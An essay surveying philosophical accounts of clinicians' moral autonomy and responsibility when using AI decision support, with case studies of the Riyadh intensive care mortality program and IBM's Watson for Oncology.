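# Human moral autonomy as a design target for AI decision support used by clinicians

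## Moral autonomy and why it matters in clinical decisions

Moral autonomy is a person's capacity to judge by principles they accept, act on that judgement and answer for it. Philosophers have debated the idea since the eighteenth century. It has become a practical concern in hospitals because software now gives doctors and nurses predictions and recommendations about individual patients, including about who should get an intensive care bed. Patients and courts still expect clinicians to make these decisions and answer for them. Anyone who designs or buys such software therefore needs to ask how much of their own moral judgement clinicians still exercise when they use it, and why that judgement deserves protection.

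*AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems as a Patient-Power-Up* (Parsons, Adams and Engelberts, 2025) describes an ordinary case, an elderly patient with a broken hip. Studies of frail patients with little time left suggest that pain relief and comfort without an operation may be the better course, though surgery often looks like the obvious choice, because those patients report about the same quality of life and satisfaction with their treatment. Suppose, using invented figures, that a program puts this patient's chance of being alive in six months at 70 per cent with surgery and 45 per cent without it. Whether those estimates are right is a factual question. Whether the extra chance is worth an operation and weeks in hospital, for a woman who may dread the ward more than dying, is a moral question that more data on hip fractures would not settle. Similarly, when a doctor reads an 8 per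 cent survival estimate for a patient on a ventilator, the estimate may be accurate, but someone still has to judge whether that chance is high enough to continue treatment.

Edmund Pellegrino, an American physician and philosopher, divided clinical judgement into three questions: what may be wrong with the patient, what medicine can do about it, and what the clinician should do for this patient. Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, use this scheme to argue that AI can help with diagnosis and set out the treatment options, but that deciding what to do takes a person who can fit the evidence to the patient's values. The division is less clear in practice, because a program that ranks treatments must use some standard of better and worse, and that standard already answers part of the question of what to do.

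### What a decision support system does

A decision support system is software that gives a clinician information, a prediction or a recommendation about a particular patient. Older systems apply rules that human experts wrote. Many newer ones use machine learning, and *Physician’s autonomy in the face of AI support* (Funer and Wiesing, 2024) describes how they work. Developers give an algorithm the records of many past patients and choose a target, such as death within thirty days. The algorithm finds correlations between the records and the target. When a clinician enters a new patient's data, the program compares the data with those correlations and returns a probability. Some of the correlations may be new to medicine, and some may be too complex for anyone to check for plausibility.

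A decision support tool can give the clinician a bare risk figure, a list of options or a single recommended treatment. Omeljančiuk and colleagues distinguish these tools from programs that read scans and from generative tools that transcribe and summarise the consultation. The difference matters for judgement because a doctor who doubts a program's reading of a scan can look at the scan again, but she has nothing comparable to check when she doubts a probability.

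Funer and Wiesing, medical ethicists at Tübingen, report a wide consensus that software should support human decisions about patients and never replace them. This consensus settles less than it seems to, because a doctor who approves whatever appears on the screen still formally makes the decision but exercises no judgment.

### Kant, Scanlon and Dworkin

*Autonomy* combines the Greek words for self and law, and Immanuel Kant used it almost literally. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he called a will autonomous when it is a law to itself. On this view, a moral requirement binds people because their own reason can will it as a law for everyone, not because of threats, rewards or appetites. This is much stricter than doing as one likes. A doctor who prolongs treatment because he cannot face the conversation with the family is following an inclination, and Kant would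 not have counted that as autonomy. He used *heteronomy* for the opposite condition, in which something outside the will supplies the rule. *Safeguarding Autonomy* (Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona, 2025) uses *heteronomy* for situations in which a machine learning system's output, rather than the user's own choice, drives a decision.

On Kant's account, counting how often clinicians agree with a system cannot by itself show whether they are morally autonomous. One doctor might withdraw treatment because a score fell below a cut-off, and have no other reason to give. A colleague might ask what the cut-off is for, agree with it in this case, and withdraw treatment too. Both would be doing what the program recommended, but only the colleague would have made a moral judgement.

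In the 1970s, T. M. Scanlon used the idea of autonomy to argue for limits on state power over speech. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, his autonomous person regards her beliefs as hers alone to decide, weighs conflicting reasons for acting herself, and must be able to show that her beliefs are reasonable. Scanlon allowed her to rely on the judgement of others if she has her own reasons for thinking they are likely to be right. This condition fits clinical decisions well, since a doctor may rely on a survival estimate if she has grounds for trusting it with this sort of patient. Scanlon later stopped basing his argument about speech on autonomy because he found the concept too vague.

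Gerald Dworkin (1988), in *Moral autonomy*, similarly complained that philosophers had used one name for very different notions, and that the resulting claims ranged from the trivially true to the profoundly false. His essay opens with a passage from Kant and another from Hegel, who held that being moral means living by the moral tradition of one's own country. Hegel's point has some force in medicine, where nobody invents ethics from scratch and young doctors learn about consent and confidentiality from teachers and codes. Dworkin defines morally autonomous people as those who bear responsibility for the moral theory they accept and the principles they apply. This definition allows for inherited principles because it does not require originality. A nurse can take her principles from a professional code and still take responsibility for them, if she is prepared to defend both the code and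 how she applies it to a particular patient.

Moral autonomy in this sense is also narrower than personal autonomy. Darwall's *Value of Autonomy* defines personal autonomy as governing one's conduct by the values one cherishes most, and moral autonomy as choosing in accord with one's moral convictions. A surgeon who values her career above everything and turns away a high-risk patient to protect her results may be exercising personal autonomy while acting against her moral convictions.

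### Judging with the help of others

Relational accounts of autonomy hold that people acquire the capacity to judge from others and usually exercise it in their company. Kant and Scanlon, by contrast, can leave the impression of a solitary judge who owes nothing to anyone. Writers on technology have not settled which view of autonomy they mean. *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?* (Bennett, Metatla and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 161 papers on human-computer interaction and found that few gave a specific definition, and that they differed on whether autonomy lies in independence or interdependence.

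The philosopher Joel Anderson compares outside help to scaffolding. Parsons and colleagues apply his account to patients. A patient who discusses a hip operation with her daughter and her doctor remains autonomous, and may come to understand her own values better, as long as she still feels that the decision is hers. The idea can also apply to clinicians, who consult colleagues, ethics committees and the night nurse who knows the family. Software could be one more support of this kind. But Anderson counts help as scaffolding only if the person engages with it skilfully, which rules out nudges into behaviour that someone adopts without thought. Parsons and colleagues warn that blind deference to AI erodes both clinicians' and patients' trust in their own judgement.

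The weakness of the relational view is that it relies on how the decision feels to the doctor. A display can steer her without her noticing, and she will then feel that the decision is entirely hers. Funer and Wiesing cite the worry that outputs guide physicians more than the physicians realise. Scanlon's requirement helps because the doctor must be able to defend the decision with reasons, and feeling that it is hers is not enough.

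### The patient, the profession and the machine

Patient autonomy is a patient's right to make decisions about their own care, including bad ones. A competent patient may refuse the hip operation for a poor reason or for none, but the clinician may not recommend whatever she likes. The clinician's moral autonomy supports the patient's when she uses her judgement to find out what the patient wants and to explain plainly what each option would involve. It limits the patient's when someone asks her to do something she believes is wrong. Funer and Wiesing quote the International Code of Medical Ethics, which allows a doctor to refuse a lawful intervention on grounds of conscience if the refusal does not harm or discriminate against the patient or endanger the patient's health.

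Professional autonomy is the freedom that law and custom give a profession to decide how to do its work. It can grow while the moral autonomy of individual members shrinks. If a medical society required every intensive care doctor to follow one scoring tool, it would be exercising the profession's autonomy while leaving each doctor less room to judge.

Engineers use "autonomy" in another sense, to describe vehicles and programs that run without step-by-step human control. Bennett and colleagues set this usage aside in their review, and it has little to do with morality. An infusion pump could be highly autonomous in this sense without accepting any principle or being responsible for what it does.

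### Reasons for protecting clinicians' moral autonomy

When a patient comes to harm, or a family asks why treatment stopped, someone has to be answerable. Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that software cannot fill this role, because a moral agent must understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and in their view AI systems do none of these. Gordon and Gunkel, whom they discuss, refuse to exclude AI from moral agency merely because it lacks intrinsic properties such as free will. But the practical case for keeping a human answerable doesn't depend on a theory of consciousness. Software cannot be penalized for its mistakes in any way that matters to it, while a family can question a doctor and a licensing board can revoke her license.

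For compensation, it may well be better to have the hospital or the manufacturer answer for a decision instead of the clinician. That does less for a family who want to know why the doctors switched off this particular ventilator, since nobody at the manufacturer weighed the case. A harder problem is that a signature does not make a person answerable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) points out that traditional accounts picture a human agent whose action has direct and well-defined consequences, and that technology complicates this by affecting which decisions people make and how they make them. Jeroen van den Hoven has even argued that people who work with expert systems can lose moral responsibility for the accidents they cause, though *How to be a responsible slave* (2009) disputes this. Answerability is therefore a reason to give clinicians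 the real means to judge, not a reason to keep a doctor's name on decisions she had no way to assess.

Recommendations also contain value judgements. Developers choose which outcome a model predicts, and survival is easier to record than whether the patient finds life worth living. They also set the threshold for high risk. Sometimes they have to settle for the data available. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues give the example of criminal justice, where developers want to predict reoffending but have records only of rearrest and reconviction, which leave out crimes the police missed. Funer and Wiesing ask whether it is acceptable for a tool to do more harm to one group of patients because it greatly benefits a larger group, which cannot be determined statistically.

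A clinician needs at least to be able to recognise the value judgement in a software recommendation, whether or not she shares it. If she mistakes the recommendation for a plain medical fact, she cannot tell the patient that it rests on a choice, and the patient has no chance to object. The presence of value judgements in the software does not prove that the clinician's own values should prevail. Doctors seldom write their values down, and a threshold set through open debate may deserve more weight in a patient's care than one physician's hunch.

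Another argument for clinicians' moral autonomy is that data miss some differences between patients. As Funer and Wiesing put it, people whom the training data do not represent and factors that nobody measured do not exist for an AI tool. Vierhout (2024) worries similarly that technologies such as BAIT, a Dutch system that derives its advice from experts' choices, may leave out important motives that are hard to identify. This argument, too, can justify too much. A doctor who sets a prediction aside because her patient is "different" may have noticed something real or may be fooling herself, and philosophical argument cannot establish how often each happens. Funer and Wiesing do limit the differences that count, including the patient's characteristics, preferences and abilities but excluding monetary incentives in the reimbursement system. The argument is strongest for preferences, because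 a program may have no data on them and the clinician can ask the patient about them.

Patients' reliance on a person's judgement is a weaker reason to value clinicians' moral autonomy. Pellegrino held that a doctor makes a public commitment, the "act of profession", to use her knowledge for the good of the sick. Omeljančiuk and colleagues add that delegating the response to suffering leaves patients with nobody to entrust with their vulnerability. This argument is partly a prediction about what patients want, and its support is mostly philosophical. Some patients might prefer a good program to an exhausted doctor. A kind doctor could also provide human company while only reading out the program's verdict, but this would mislead the patient, who believes she is hearing a medical opinion. Informed consent also requires the clinician to explain the reasons behind a recommendation, and this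 doctor could offer only the program's track record.

### The case for giving way to the machine

Funer and Wiesing want to protect physicians' judgement, but they also give a strong argument for limiting it. Patients may run their lives as they please because the lives are theirs, whereas doctors are free to decide because medicine needs someone who can adapt general knowledge to a particular patient. If something else does this better, doctors' freedom may justifiably shrink. Physicians have no right to ignore a tool that demonstrably leads to better decisions for the patient's well-being and will. Their reasoning can be taken further. If doctors who overrule a system do worse by their patients, on average, than the system alone, then the right to overrule harms some patients' health, and protecting the doctor's moral integrity begins to look like putting doctors' interests ahead of patients'.

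Funer and Wiesing compare doctors who have a tool with doctors who don't. Evidence of that sort would support a duty to consult the system, but not a duty to obey it. They explicitly keep the doctor's right, and sometimes her obligation, to depart from a recommendation when she has arguments that it is not the best for her patient. Their analysis is conceptual, and they do not try to resolve the empirical question of whether obedience would serve patients better.

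If a hospital showed that its program predicts six-month survival more accurately than its surgeons do, it should trust the program about survival. It would still not know whether a woman with a broken hip ought to have surgery, because that depends on what counts as a good outcome for her. Anyone who claims that the program serves patients better has already taken a position on that question. Developers could add patients' preferences to the inputs, which would reduce the doctor's role, but someone would still have to judge whether the patient understood the choice when she stated her preference and whether she would say the same now.

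Others reject the premise that a doctor's freedom is only a means. Funer and Wiesing themselves distinguish professional decision-making from the personal autonomy a doctor has as a human being with a conscience, and they expect AI not to affect her personal autonomy. That seems too hasty, because a doctor who ends life support on a program's advice has taken part in a death. If doing so was wrong by her own principles, the program's good average results will be little comfort. Her conscience entitles her to step aside and hand over to a colleague, but not to provide worse care.

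Omeljančiuk and colleagues go furthest in defending clinical judgement, which they treat as part of medicine itself. Even they accept that a clinician who declines an error-reducing tool without justification has failed in her professional responsibility. The two camps are therefore close on factual questions, where the argument from patients' benefit should mostly prevail. That argument is much weaker on the question of what to do with the facts. Triage complicates this, because giving one patient a bed can mean refusing another. Funer and Wiesing grant that fair use of scarce resources can justify limits on a doctor's freedom, but they don't develop the point, although it is the strongest reason to put a common rule ahead of individual judgement.

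### The Tübingen conditions

A patient's consent is valid only if the patient has adequate information, is competent and chooses voluntarily. Funer and Wiesing apply this model to the physician who works with AI and derive three conditions for her autonomy: sufficient information, sufficient competence and the freedom to deviate for good reason.

Before a doctor uses the tool, she needs a reliable evaluation of its data and of the evidence that it benefits patients. She then needs enough information to assess a recommendation for the patient at hand, and how much is enough depends on what is at stake. Funer and Wiesing do not require her to understand how every output came about, because evidence-based medicine already judges treatments by whether they work, whatever the mechanism. They still value explanations, which can help a doctor spot that her patient belongs to a group the tool may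 harm. They cite Amann and colleagues for the view that developers who can explain a model's output have a duty to do so.

Competence means being able to use the recommendation in a conversation with the patient. The doctor should know the tool's error rates, what data went into it, which task it suits and how relying on it affects her own skills. Disagreement is difficult, for instance when a professional guideline favours one treatment and the program another. Funer and Wiesing note that a person who contradicts an algorithm often has to produce more and better evidence than went into the algorithm's output. Agreement also carries a risk. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite an estimate by Rosenbacke and colleagues that uncritical acceptance of an AI's agreement leads to errors in 5 to 30 per cent of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. This is closely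 related to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence speaks against it. Explanations of the output did not meaningfully reduce the problem, which is a reason to doubt that information can substitute for competence.

A doctor's freedom to deviate from an AI recommendation depends more on the hospital than on the software. Funer and Wiesing know of nobody who proposes requiring doctors to follow AI. But a recommendation can become binding in practice if the doctor fears that a court will hold any departure against her, has no time in her schedule to review the recommendation, or has a financial incentive to follow it. Funer and Wiesing also warn against designs that require a physician to check output that she is unable to check. The condition that a doctor deviate "for good reason" protects her if she can explain why this patient needs something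 else, but not if she is acting out of habit or pride.

Subías-Beltrán and colleagues include forming the set of options in their model of decision-making, a step the Tübingen list lacks. They describe a tunnel vision in which users assume that the options on the screen are the only ones. If a program compared two surgical techniques for the broken hip, a surgeon with good information, ample competence and complete freedom could pick the better technique without ever asking whether to operate. Noticing that a situation raises a moral question is a separate ability. Yildiz (2021), in *The Human in Command*, makes it central to a definition of moral autonomy that requires responsibility and authority for "moral supervision" of both the situation and the system. Moral supervision means noticing that a situation raises a moral question, judging how much it matters and taking charge of the decision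 when needed.

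## The argument that dependence on an expert system removes responsibility

Funer and Wiesing's conditions assume that a hospital can put a doctor in a position to judge a program's advice. The philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven argued in 1998 that some computerised workplaces make this impossible. He was writing about expert systems, which store or generate information for people who have to make decisions. In one of his cases, French police officers killed the driver of a car because a computer had given them false information that the car was stolen. The officers caused the death, but van den Hoven doubted that people in such a position are morally responsible for the consequences.

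In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, Van den Hoven uses "epistemic empowerment" for the way computers improve human reasoning. He warns that this improvement may bring users to a point where "their cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp", meaning that they can do more than they can answer for.

### The argument in steps

Emma Rooksby criticises the 1998 argument in *How to be a responsible slave*, and her account of it yields these steps:

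1. The user depends on the system for what she believes. She has good reason to think its output is true but cannot check it herself.
2. She is "narrowly embedded" in a workplace of which the system is part, so she has no practical way to question it.
3. A user who is both dependent and narrowly embedded is "epistemically enslaved" to the system.
4. An epistemically enslaved user does not know the grounds for what she believes, so she lacks intellectual autonomy.
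5. Without intellectual autonomy she cannot decide for herself what to do, or fully justify her actions to others.
6. Moral autonomy consists partly in doing those two things, and moral responsibility requires moral autonomy.
7. She is therefore not morally responsible for a disaster that results from the system's error, even if her own act caused it.

Depending on an expert is harmless in itself. This idea comes from the philosopher John Hardwig, who believed in relativity because he had good reason to think that physicists had good reason to believe it. Van den Hoven thinks dependence becomes harmful under narrow embedding, which has four conditions: users cannot inspect the system, they decide under pressure, errors may be hidden, and the ordinary ways of questioning an expert therefore stop working.

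### The Riyadh program at the bedside

In August 1994 David Bihari, the director of intensive care at Guy's Hospital in London, said on BBC television that budget cuts would force him to use a computer to help decide whose treatment to stop. The software, the Riyadh Intensive Care Program, displayed a coffin for any patient unlikely to survive ninety days, according to The Independent's *'Death by computer' proposition dismissed*. The hospital trust replied that it used the program only to audit the unit's performance, and that Bihari had no authority to use it in clinical decisions. Bihari answered in *Computers do not decide to stop life support* that doctors and families make these decisions, and that it would be unethical to ignore information the program could provide.

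Suppose an intensivist uses such a program, and a coffin appears beside the name of a man on a ventilator. She has some reason to trust it. Chang, Lee and Jacobs (1989), in *Accuracy of decisions to withdraw therapy in critically ill patients*, asked two doctors and the unit's nurses to predict each day which patients would die, and compared their predictions with those of a computer model that tracked daily scores of illness and organ failure. The staff's false-positive rate for predicting death was between 7.7 and 16.7 per cent, while the model made no false predictions of death. An intensivist who had read this could reasonably think the coffin more reliable than her own impression, which is the dependence van den Hoven's argument requires.

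She can look up the patient's scores, but she cannot retrace at the bedside how the program weighs them against the outcomes of hundreds of earlier patients. This difficulty has probably grown since. In *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care*, Beil, Proft and colleagues (2019) report that AI methods have outperformed conventional prediction models in several medical applications, and they expect these methods' technical characteristics to create new ethical problems for intensivists.

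Pressure is harder to establish. Van den Hoven uses the term for situations in which someone must decide with very little time and no access to outside expertise. Bihari described a severe shortage of beds, with perhaps one in four referred patients refused admission. But the decision to stop treatment seldom has to be made within minutes. Atkinson et al. (1994), in *Identification of futility in intensive-care*, found a median survival of two days after a prediction of death, which is usually long enough to call a colleague and talk to the family. The condition fits better when two patients need the unit's only free bed at three in the morning.

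The Riyadh program supports van den Hoven most strongly on hidden error. He lists mistakes in a system's model of the world, brittleness, bugs, the limits of testing, and unpredictable behaviour when systems are connected. Atkinson et al. applied an organ failure score to 3,600 patients and predicted that 137 would die. Six of the 137 (4.4 per cent) survived, and four of them were alive with a good quality of life when the study appeared. Hope and Plenderleith (1995), in *The Riyadh-Intensive-Care-Program mortality prediction algorithm*, tested the program on 617 patients in Glasgow. It predicted death for 119, and 24 of those went home. Their overall false-positive rate was 5.2 per cent, but the figure comparable to the earlier 4.4 per cent is 20.2 per cent. A doctor who took 5.2 per cent as the chance that a prediction of death was wrong would have understated the danger about fourfold.

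Errors can also appear after testing. Arnold, Clyburn and Willis (1992), in *The Riyadh Intensive Care Program applied to a mortality analysis*, suspected that three false predictions of death late in their series were related to a change in their unit's antibiotic policy. The treatment had changed, but the software would have been the same.

If clinicians acted on the predictions, such errors would be nearly impossible to find. Chang and colleagues could count false predictions because nobody acted on them during the study. If the intensivist switches off the ventilator because of the coffin, the patient dies and the prediction appears correct, even if he would otherwise have recovered.

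All this weakens critical questioning, the last of van den Hoven's conditions. The intensivist can ask a colleague why he predicts that a patient will die, mention the falling fever and see whether he changes his mind, but she cannot question a coffin symbol in this way. Rooksby reasonably observes that this condition follows from the others and is not really separate from them.

### Laboratories, colleagues and mechanics

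Rooksby first objects that epistemic enslavement is everywhere. She cannot check her mechanic's work or the safety of the building she works in, and the experts she relies on may have made mistakes she cannot detect. These examples lack only the time pressure of epistemic enslavement, and time pressure is common in everyday life. If van den Hoven were right, people would be responsible for far less than we usually think.

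Hospital practice supports her view. An intensivist who reads that a patient's potassium is dangerously low will treat it at once, although she cannot examine the laboratory's analyser and a mislabelled sample looks like any other. If the result was wrong and the treatment harms the patient, most people would say that she had a good excuse. Van den Hoven's conclusion needs the much stronger claim that she lost her standing as a moral person when she opened the laboratory report, and few people would say that.

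A mortality program still differs from a laboratory or a colleague. The intensivist can send the laboratory a second sample. A colleague can give reasons and can be blamed for bad ones. She will often discover a wrong potassium result when the patient responds unexpectedly, whereas a wrong prediction of death goes undetected if she acts on it. Van den Hoven was especially troubled that an expert system is not a person and cannot take over the responsibility that its user loses. Rooksby replies that ordinary equipment also fails without anyone being clearly at fault. That seems right, so the differences are good reasons for a hospital to check prediction programs more carefully than it checks colleagues, but they do not show that the programs' users are no longer responsible.

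### Believing, accepting and acting

Rooksby's other objection, which she considers more serious, is that even a user who meets all the conditions keeps much of her autonomy. Van den Hoven argued that the system compels users to believe its output, because people cannot simply choose their beliefs and training teaches users to treat the system's picture of the world as accurate. Rooksby answers with L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing something, which means feeling that it is true, and accepting it, which means deciding to reason and act as if it were. An air traffic controller may see a plane heading for a runway that her computer lists as clear. She may believe that the runway isn't clear but accept that it is, because the system is usually more reliable than she is. After a crash, she would defend her decision to defer as rational rather than claim that she had no choice.

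The distinction gives judgement only limited protection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts how the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Two nearby warships had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but their captains did not dispute the Vincennes' identification because they thought its sophisticated Aegis system gave its crew information they lacked. They set aside their own view although nothing compelled them to, and an intensivist who privately doubts the coffin may do the same.

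Rooksby's point about action is stronger. Even if the French officers could not help believing that the car was stolen, nobody had told them to shoot. She borrows Ronald Milo's test, under which ignorance excuses an act only if the person could not reasonably have avoided the ignorance and, given that ignorance, could not have avoided the act. The officers could have done something less deadly while believing the car was stolen, so they remain responsible for how they used the information.

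A predicted 95 per cent chance of death does not settle whether the patient would want to take the remaining chance, or whether his family needs another day. Richard Nicholson, who edited the *Bulletin of Medical Ethics*, told The Independent in 1994, "The computer doesn't switch off the ventilator, the doctor does." Gant, who supported such programs, argued in *Computerised predictions of mortality* that if computers consistently outperformed doctors, medicine should entrust part of the decision to them, as airlines do. But he doubted that a computer could ever reliably predict when spending large sums on a patient becomes unethical.

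Van den Hoven's description of the workplace holds up better against these objections than his conclusion does. Clinicians do depend on programs they cannot check (premise 1), and on some shifts they are also narrowly embedded (premise 2). "Epistemically enslaved" (premise 3) is a rather exaggerated name for this combination. The claim that such users lack intellectual autonomy (premise 4) is false as stated, because a doctor can know how often a program has been right with patients like hers without knowing how it reached today's result. The claim that she then cannot decide what to do (premise 5) is false whenever she has a reasonable alternative. Rooksby allows that some users have none, for instance when a system issues orders. The link between moral autonomy and responsibility (premise 6) can be accepted, but it no longer supports a general release from responsibility. Clinicians may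 still have an excuse in particular cases, and the intensivist at three in the morning might well have one.

### The duty to prepare

Van den Hoven also thought users should not be excused so easily. He took from the philosopher Robert Goodin the ideas of task responsibility, a duty to bring something about, and negative task responsibility, a duty to do no harm in the process. He added meta-task responsibility, the duty to ensure beforehand that one will be able to meet both. A driver who falls asleep at the wheel can be blamed for setting out exhausted. Similarly, an intensivist who could not question the program's output at three in the morning could have asked, weeks earlier, how the program was tested, whether the unit had changed its antibiotics since, and whom she could call at night. If she never asked, her inability to question the output excuses her only partly, if at all.

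Rooksby accepts that people have a duty to ensure their own competence, so the intensivist should make sure that she has the training to use the program. A duty to guarantee the software and everyone else's work is far less plausible. Most employees could not find a bug if they looked, and even designers cannot promise that a system has none. Having every doctor commission her own inspection would not achieve much either. Rooksby adds a political difficulty. Expert systems mix calculated results with information that people have typed in, so a junior doctor with this duty might have to investigate whether her own consultant had entered false data.

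She therefore places the duty first on the organisation, which should then divide it according to what works and what is fair. She recommends that staff get time and training for any checking they take on, and that they use calmer hours to report oddities in the system or needless time pressure. Internal ombudsmen and anonymous complaints would help those who see that the organisation has neglected its duty.

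The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s, and three of them died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the accidents to several causes, including software errors, inadequate testing and poor follow-up of accident reports. One operator had grown used to cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with safety, and tended to ignore them. She might have saved a patient by being more vigilant, but the software errors would have remained.

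Rooksby concedes that her solution may leave nobody obvious to answer for a disaster, but calls this a different sort of problem. For a hospital it is the same problem, because a patient's family will want to know who should have noticed that the program no longer suited the unit. The hospital can deal with it by naming that person in advance. Van den Hoven's position is closer to Rooksby's than her criticism suggests, because van den Hoven assigns meta-task responsibility to IT professionals as well as users, and draws conclusions about how developers should build systems.

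### The argument after machine learning

Learning systems have shifted part of the worry from what users believe to how much control people have over the machine. In 2004, Matthias described a "responsibility gap" (discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy): the less people can directly control complex technologies, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for what those technologies do. Making the software a moral agent would be a poor way to close the gap because, as Verdicchio and Perin (2022) point out, people might then argue that no human is responsible for the harm.

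Van den Hoven (2023), in *AI and Ethics*, gives a better version of his own argument. He describes settings where nobody can overrule an AI system without taking a moral risk that they cannot justify at that moment, so the person becomes, in effect, a component of the system. This version requires only that following the system be easy to defend and departing from it hard, whether or not the person believes the output. Rooksby's controller, who accepts what she disbelieves, is in that position. Medical ethics could add to the difficulty through the duty not to decline an error-reducing tool without good reason, which even Omeljančiuk and colleagues accept. Pozzi, Buijsman and van den Hoven (2025) apply the concern to medicine in *Harmful epistemic dependence on medical machine learning and its moral implications*. The term "harmful" makes their version more careful, since it allows that some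 dependence may do no harm.

How far the 2023 version applies depends on which mistake the doctor risks. If an intensivist keeps treating a man the program correctly predicts will die, he may suffer for a few more days and occupy a bed. If she stops and the program was wrong, he dies when he might have gone home, as 24 patients in Glasgow did despite the same prediction. That difference is enough to justify continuing treatment, even if she knows nothing about the software. It no longer justifies her decision if another patient will die without the bed, or if the program predicts that a treatment will save the patient and she has only a hunch that it won't.

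## Systems with built-in values: Watson for Oncology and the Munich ethics algorithm

The Riyadh program only predicted whether a patient would die, but other systems recommend a treatment. IBM sold Watson for Oncology as a way for cancer doctors to keep up with the medical literature. The value judgements in its treatment rankings were hard to see. The Munich ethics algorithm, a research prototype from 2022, gives explicit advice on moral dilemmas and displays the principles it weighs.

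### How Watson ranked cancer treatments

Watson was the IBM computer system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Oncologists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained a version of it to advise on cancer, and IBM began selling this version in about 2014. *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT carried by Scientific American, reports a price of $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many Watson products a hospital bought.

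The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall describes how Watson worked in *Computer knows best?*, an article that started a long argument about the system (McDougall, 2019). Watson extracted the patient's age, sex, cancer type and stage, test results, family history and other illnesses from the medical record. The oncologist checked these details and added anything missing. Watson then listed treatments in three colours: green for recommended, amber for worth considering and red for not recommended. For each treatment, the oncologist could open articles that Sloan Kettering's doctors had picked, others Watson had found, and information about side effects such as vomiting and anaemia.

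Accounts differ on what determined the order of the treatments. McDougall writes that Watson ranked them by statistics on disease-free survival, the time patients live after treatment without signs of cancer. STAT's reporters found that the recommendations came entirely from Sloan Kettering's doctors, who told the system which treatments they preferred for each type of patient, and that the literature search only supplied background reading. Both accounts could be true if the doctors assigned the colours and survival statistics then ordered the options within each colour. But STAT also reports that Watson was not trained to base its advice on patients' outcomes.

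The reporters watched one training session, on bladder cancer, with three oncologists and five IBM engineers. The group had to decide what Watson should recommend when a cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder seldom cured such patients and, in his experience, did not help them live longer. The group then discussed more chemotherapy combined with radiation. The radiation oncologist said that many of these choices had no trial behind them, which made it hard to know what to mark green, but that they had to fill in the colours anyway. An oncologist who later used Watson could not have told from the colour alone whether a green recommendation rested on a large trial or on a conversation like this one.

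Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the result "a very unapologetic bias". He argued that long experience is the next best thing to randomised trials, and that doctors who rarely see a certain cancer should have the benefit of it. This is a good reason to ask Sloan Kettering for its opinion, but the doctor has to know that the advice is Sloan Kettering's. Yet at a hospital in Florida, the head of thoracic oncology was telling patients that Watson amounted to "a worldwide consultation".

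The opinion built into Watson also came from fewer doctors than the hospital's name suggested. STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) describes two presentations that IBM's deputy health chief gave in 2017. One or two doctors had trained Watson for each type of cancer, using invented patients, 635 for lung cancer and 106 for ovarian cancer. In one case, a 65-year-old man with lung cancer was already bleeding severely, and Watson recommended a drug that can cause fatal bleeding. Sloan Kettering replied that it believed this was a test and involved no real patient. It also defended the use of invented cases, arguing that standards of care change so quickly that old records can teach outdated practice. The documents mention no harm to patients, and IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was neither accurate nor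 timely.

IBM's main evidence for the product was a set of concordance studies, which measured how often Watson agreed with local oncologists. *Ethics of medical AI* (Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, 2020) collects results including 96.4 per cent agreement for lung cancer in an Indian study, 83 per cent overall in a Thai one and about 40 per cent in South Korea. A Danish hospital found about 33 per cent and decided not to buy Watson. The Indian and Thai studies used a rather generous standard, counting Watson as agreeing if the doctors' choice appeared anywhere in its green or amber lists. The paper points out that even perfect agreement would show only that Watson was no worse than the doctors, and that a disagreement doesn't reveal which side was wrong. Agreement also doesn't reveal the values behind a choice, since two oncologists may both choose chemotherapy, one because the patient wants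 to live as long as possible and the other because she always chooses it.

By 2018, IBM was reporting that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. In January 2022, it agreed to sell data and analytics assets from its Watson Health division to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*). The deal excluded the core Watson technology. That July, Imaging Technology News (2022) reported that the sale was complete and that the new company was called Merative. One commentator told TechTarget that IBM had never recovered from its early missteps, especially in cancer care.

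### McDougall's objection, with an example

McDougall's objection would still apply if Watson were much more accurate. She argues that Watson ranked treatments to maximise lifespan, a value the patient had not chosen and the screen did not state. Patients have different values, so the ranking could be wrong for a particular patient. She also thinks that a ranked list does not prompt doctors or patients to notice that the ranking depends on values, and that they may take it for the correct answer. McDougall warns that medicine may move back towards paternalism if the value judgements in such systems are "fixed and covert".

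Suppose a 74-year-old man with advanced cancer can have intensive chemotherapy or a milder treatment. In the invented figures below, quality of life runs from 0 (as bad as being dead) to 1 (full health).

| | Intensive chemotherapy | Milder treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Average survival | 30 months | 22 months |
| Quality of life | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Survival multiplied by quality | 15 months | 17.6 months |

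Chemotherapy ranks first by survival, but the milder treatment ranks first by quality of life and by quality-adjusted life years, which health economists calculate by multiplying the two. If this man minded the side effects less and rated life with them at 0.6, chemotherapy would come to 18 quality-adjusted months and rank first on that measure too, even though his cancer and the medical evidence would be the same.

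An oncologist who sees chemotherapy in green and the milder treatment in amber will probably discuss chemotherapy first. McDougall's worry about the wrong order concerns patient autonomy, while her worry that nobody notices the built-in values concerns the oncologist's own moral autonomy, because oncologists cannot exercise moral supervision over a question they haven't noticed.

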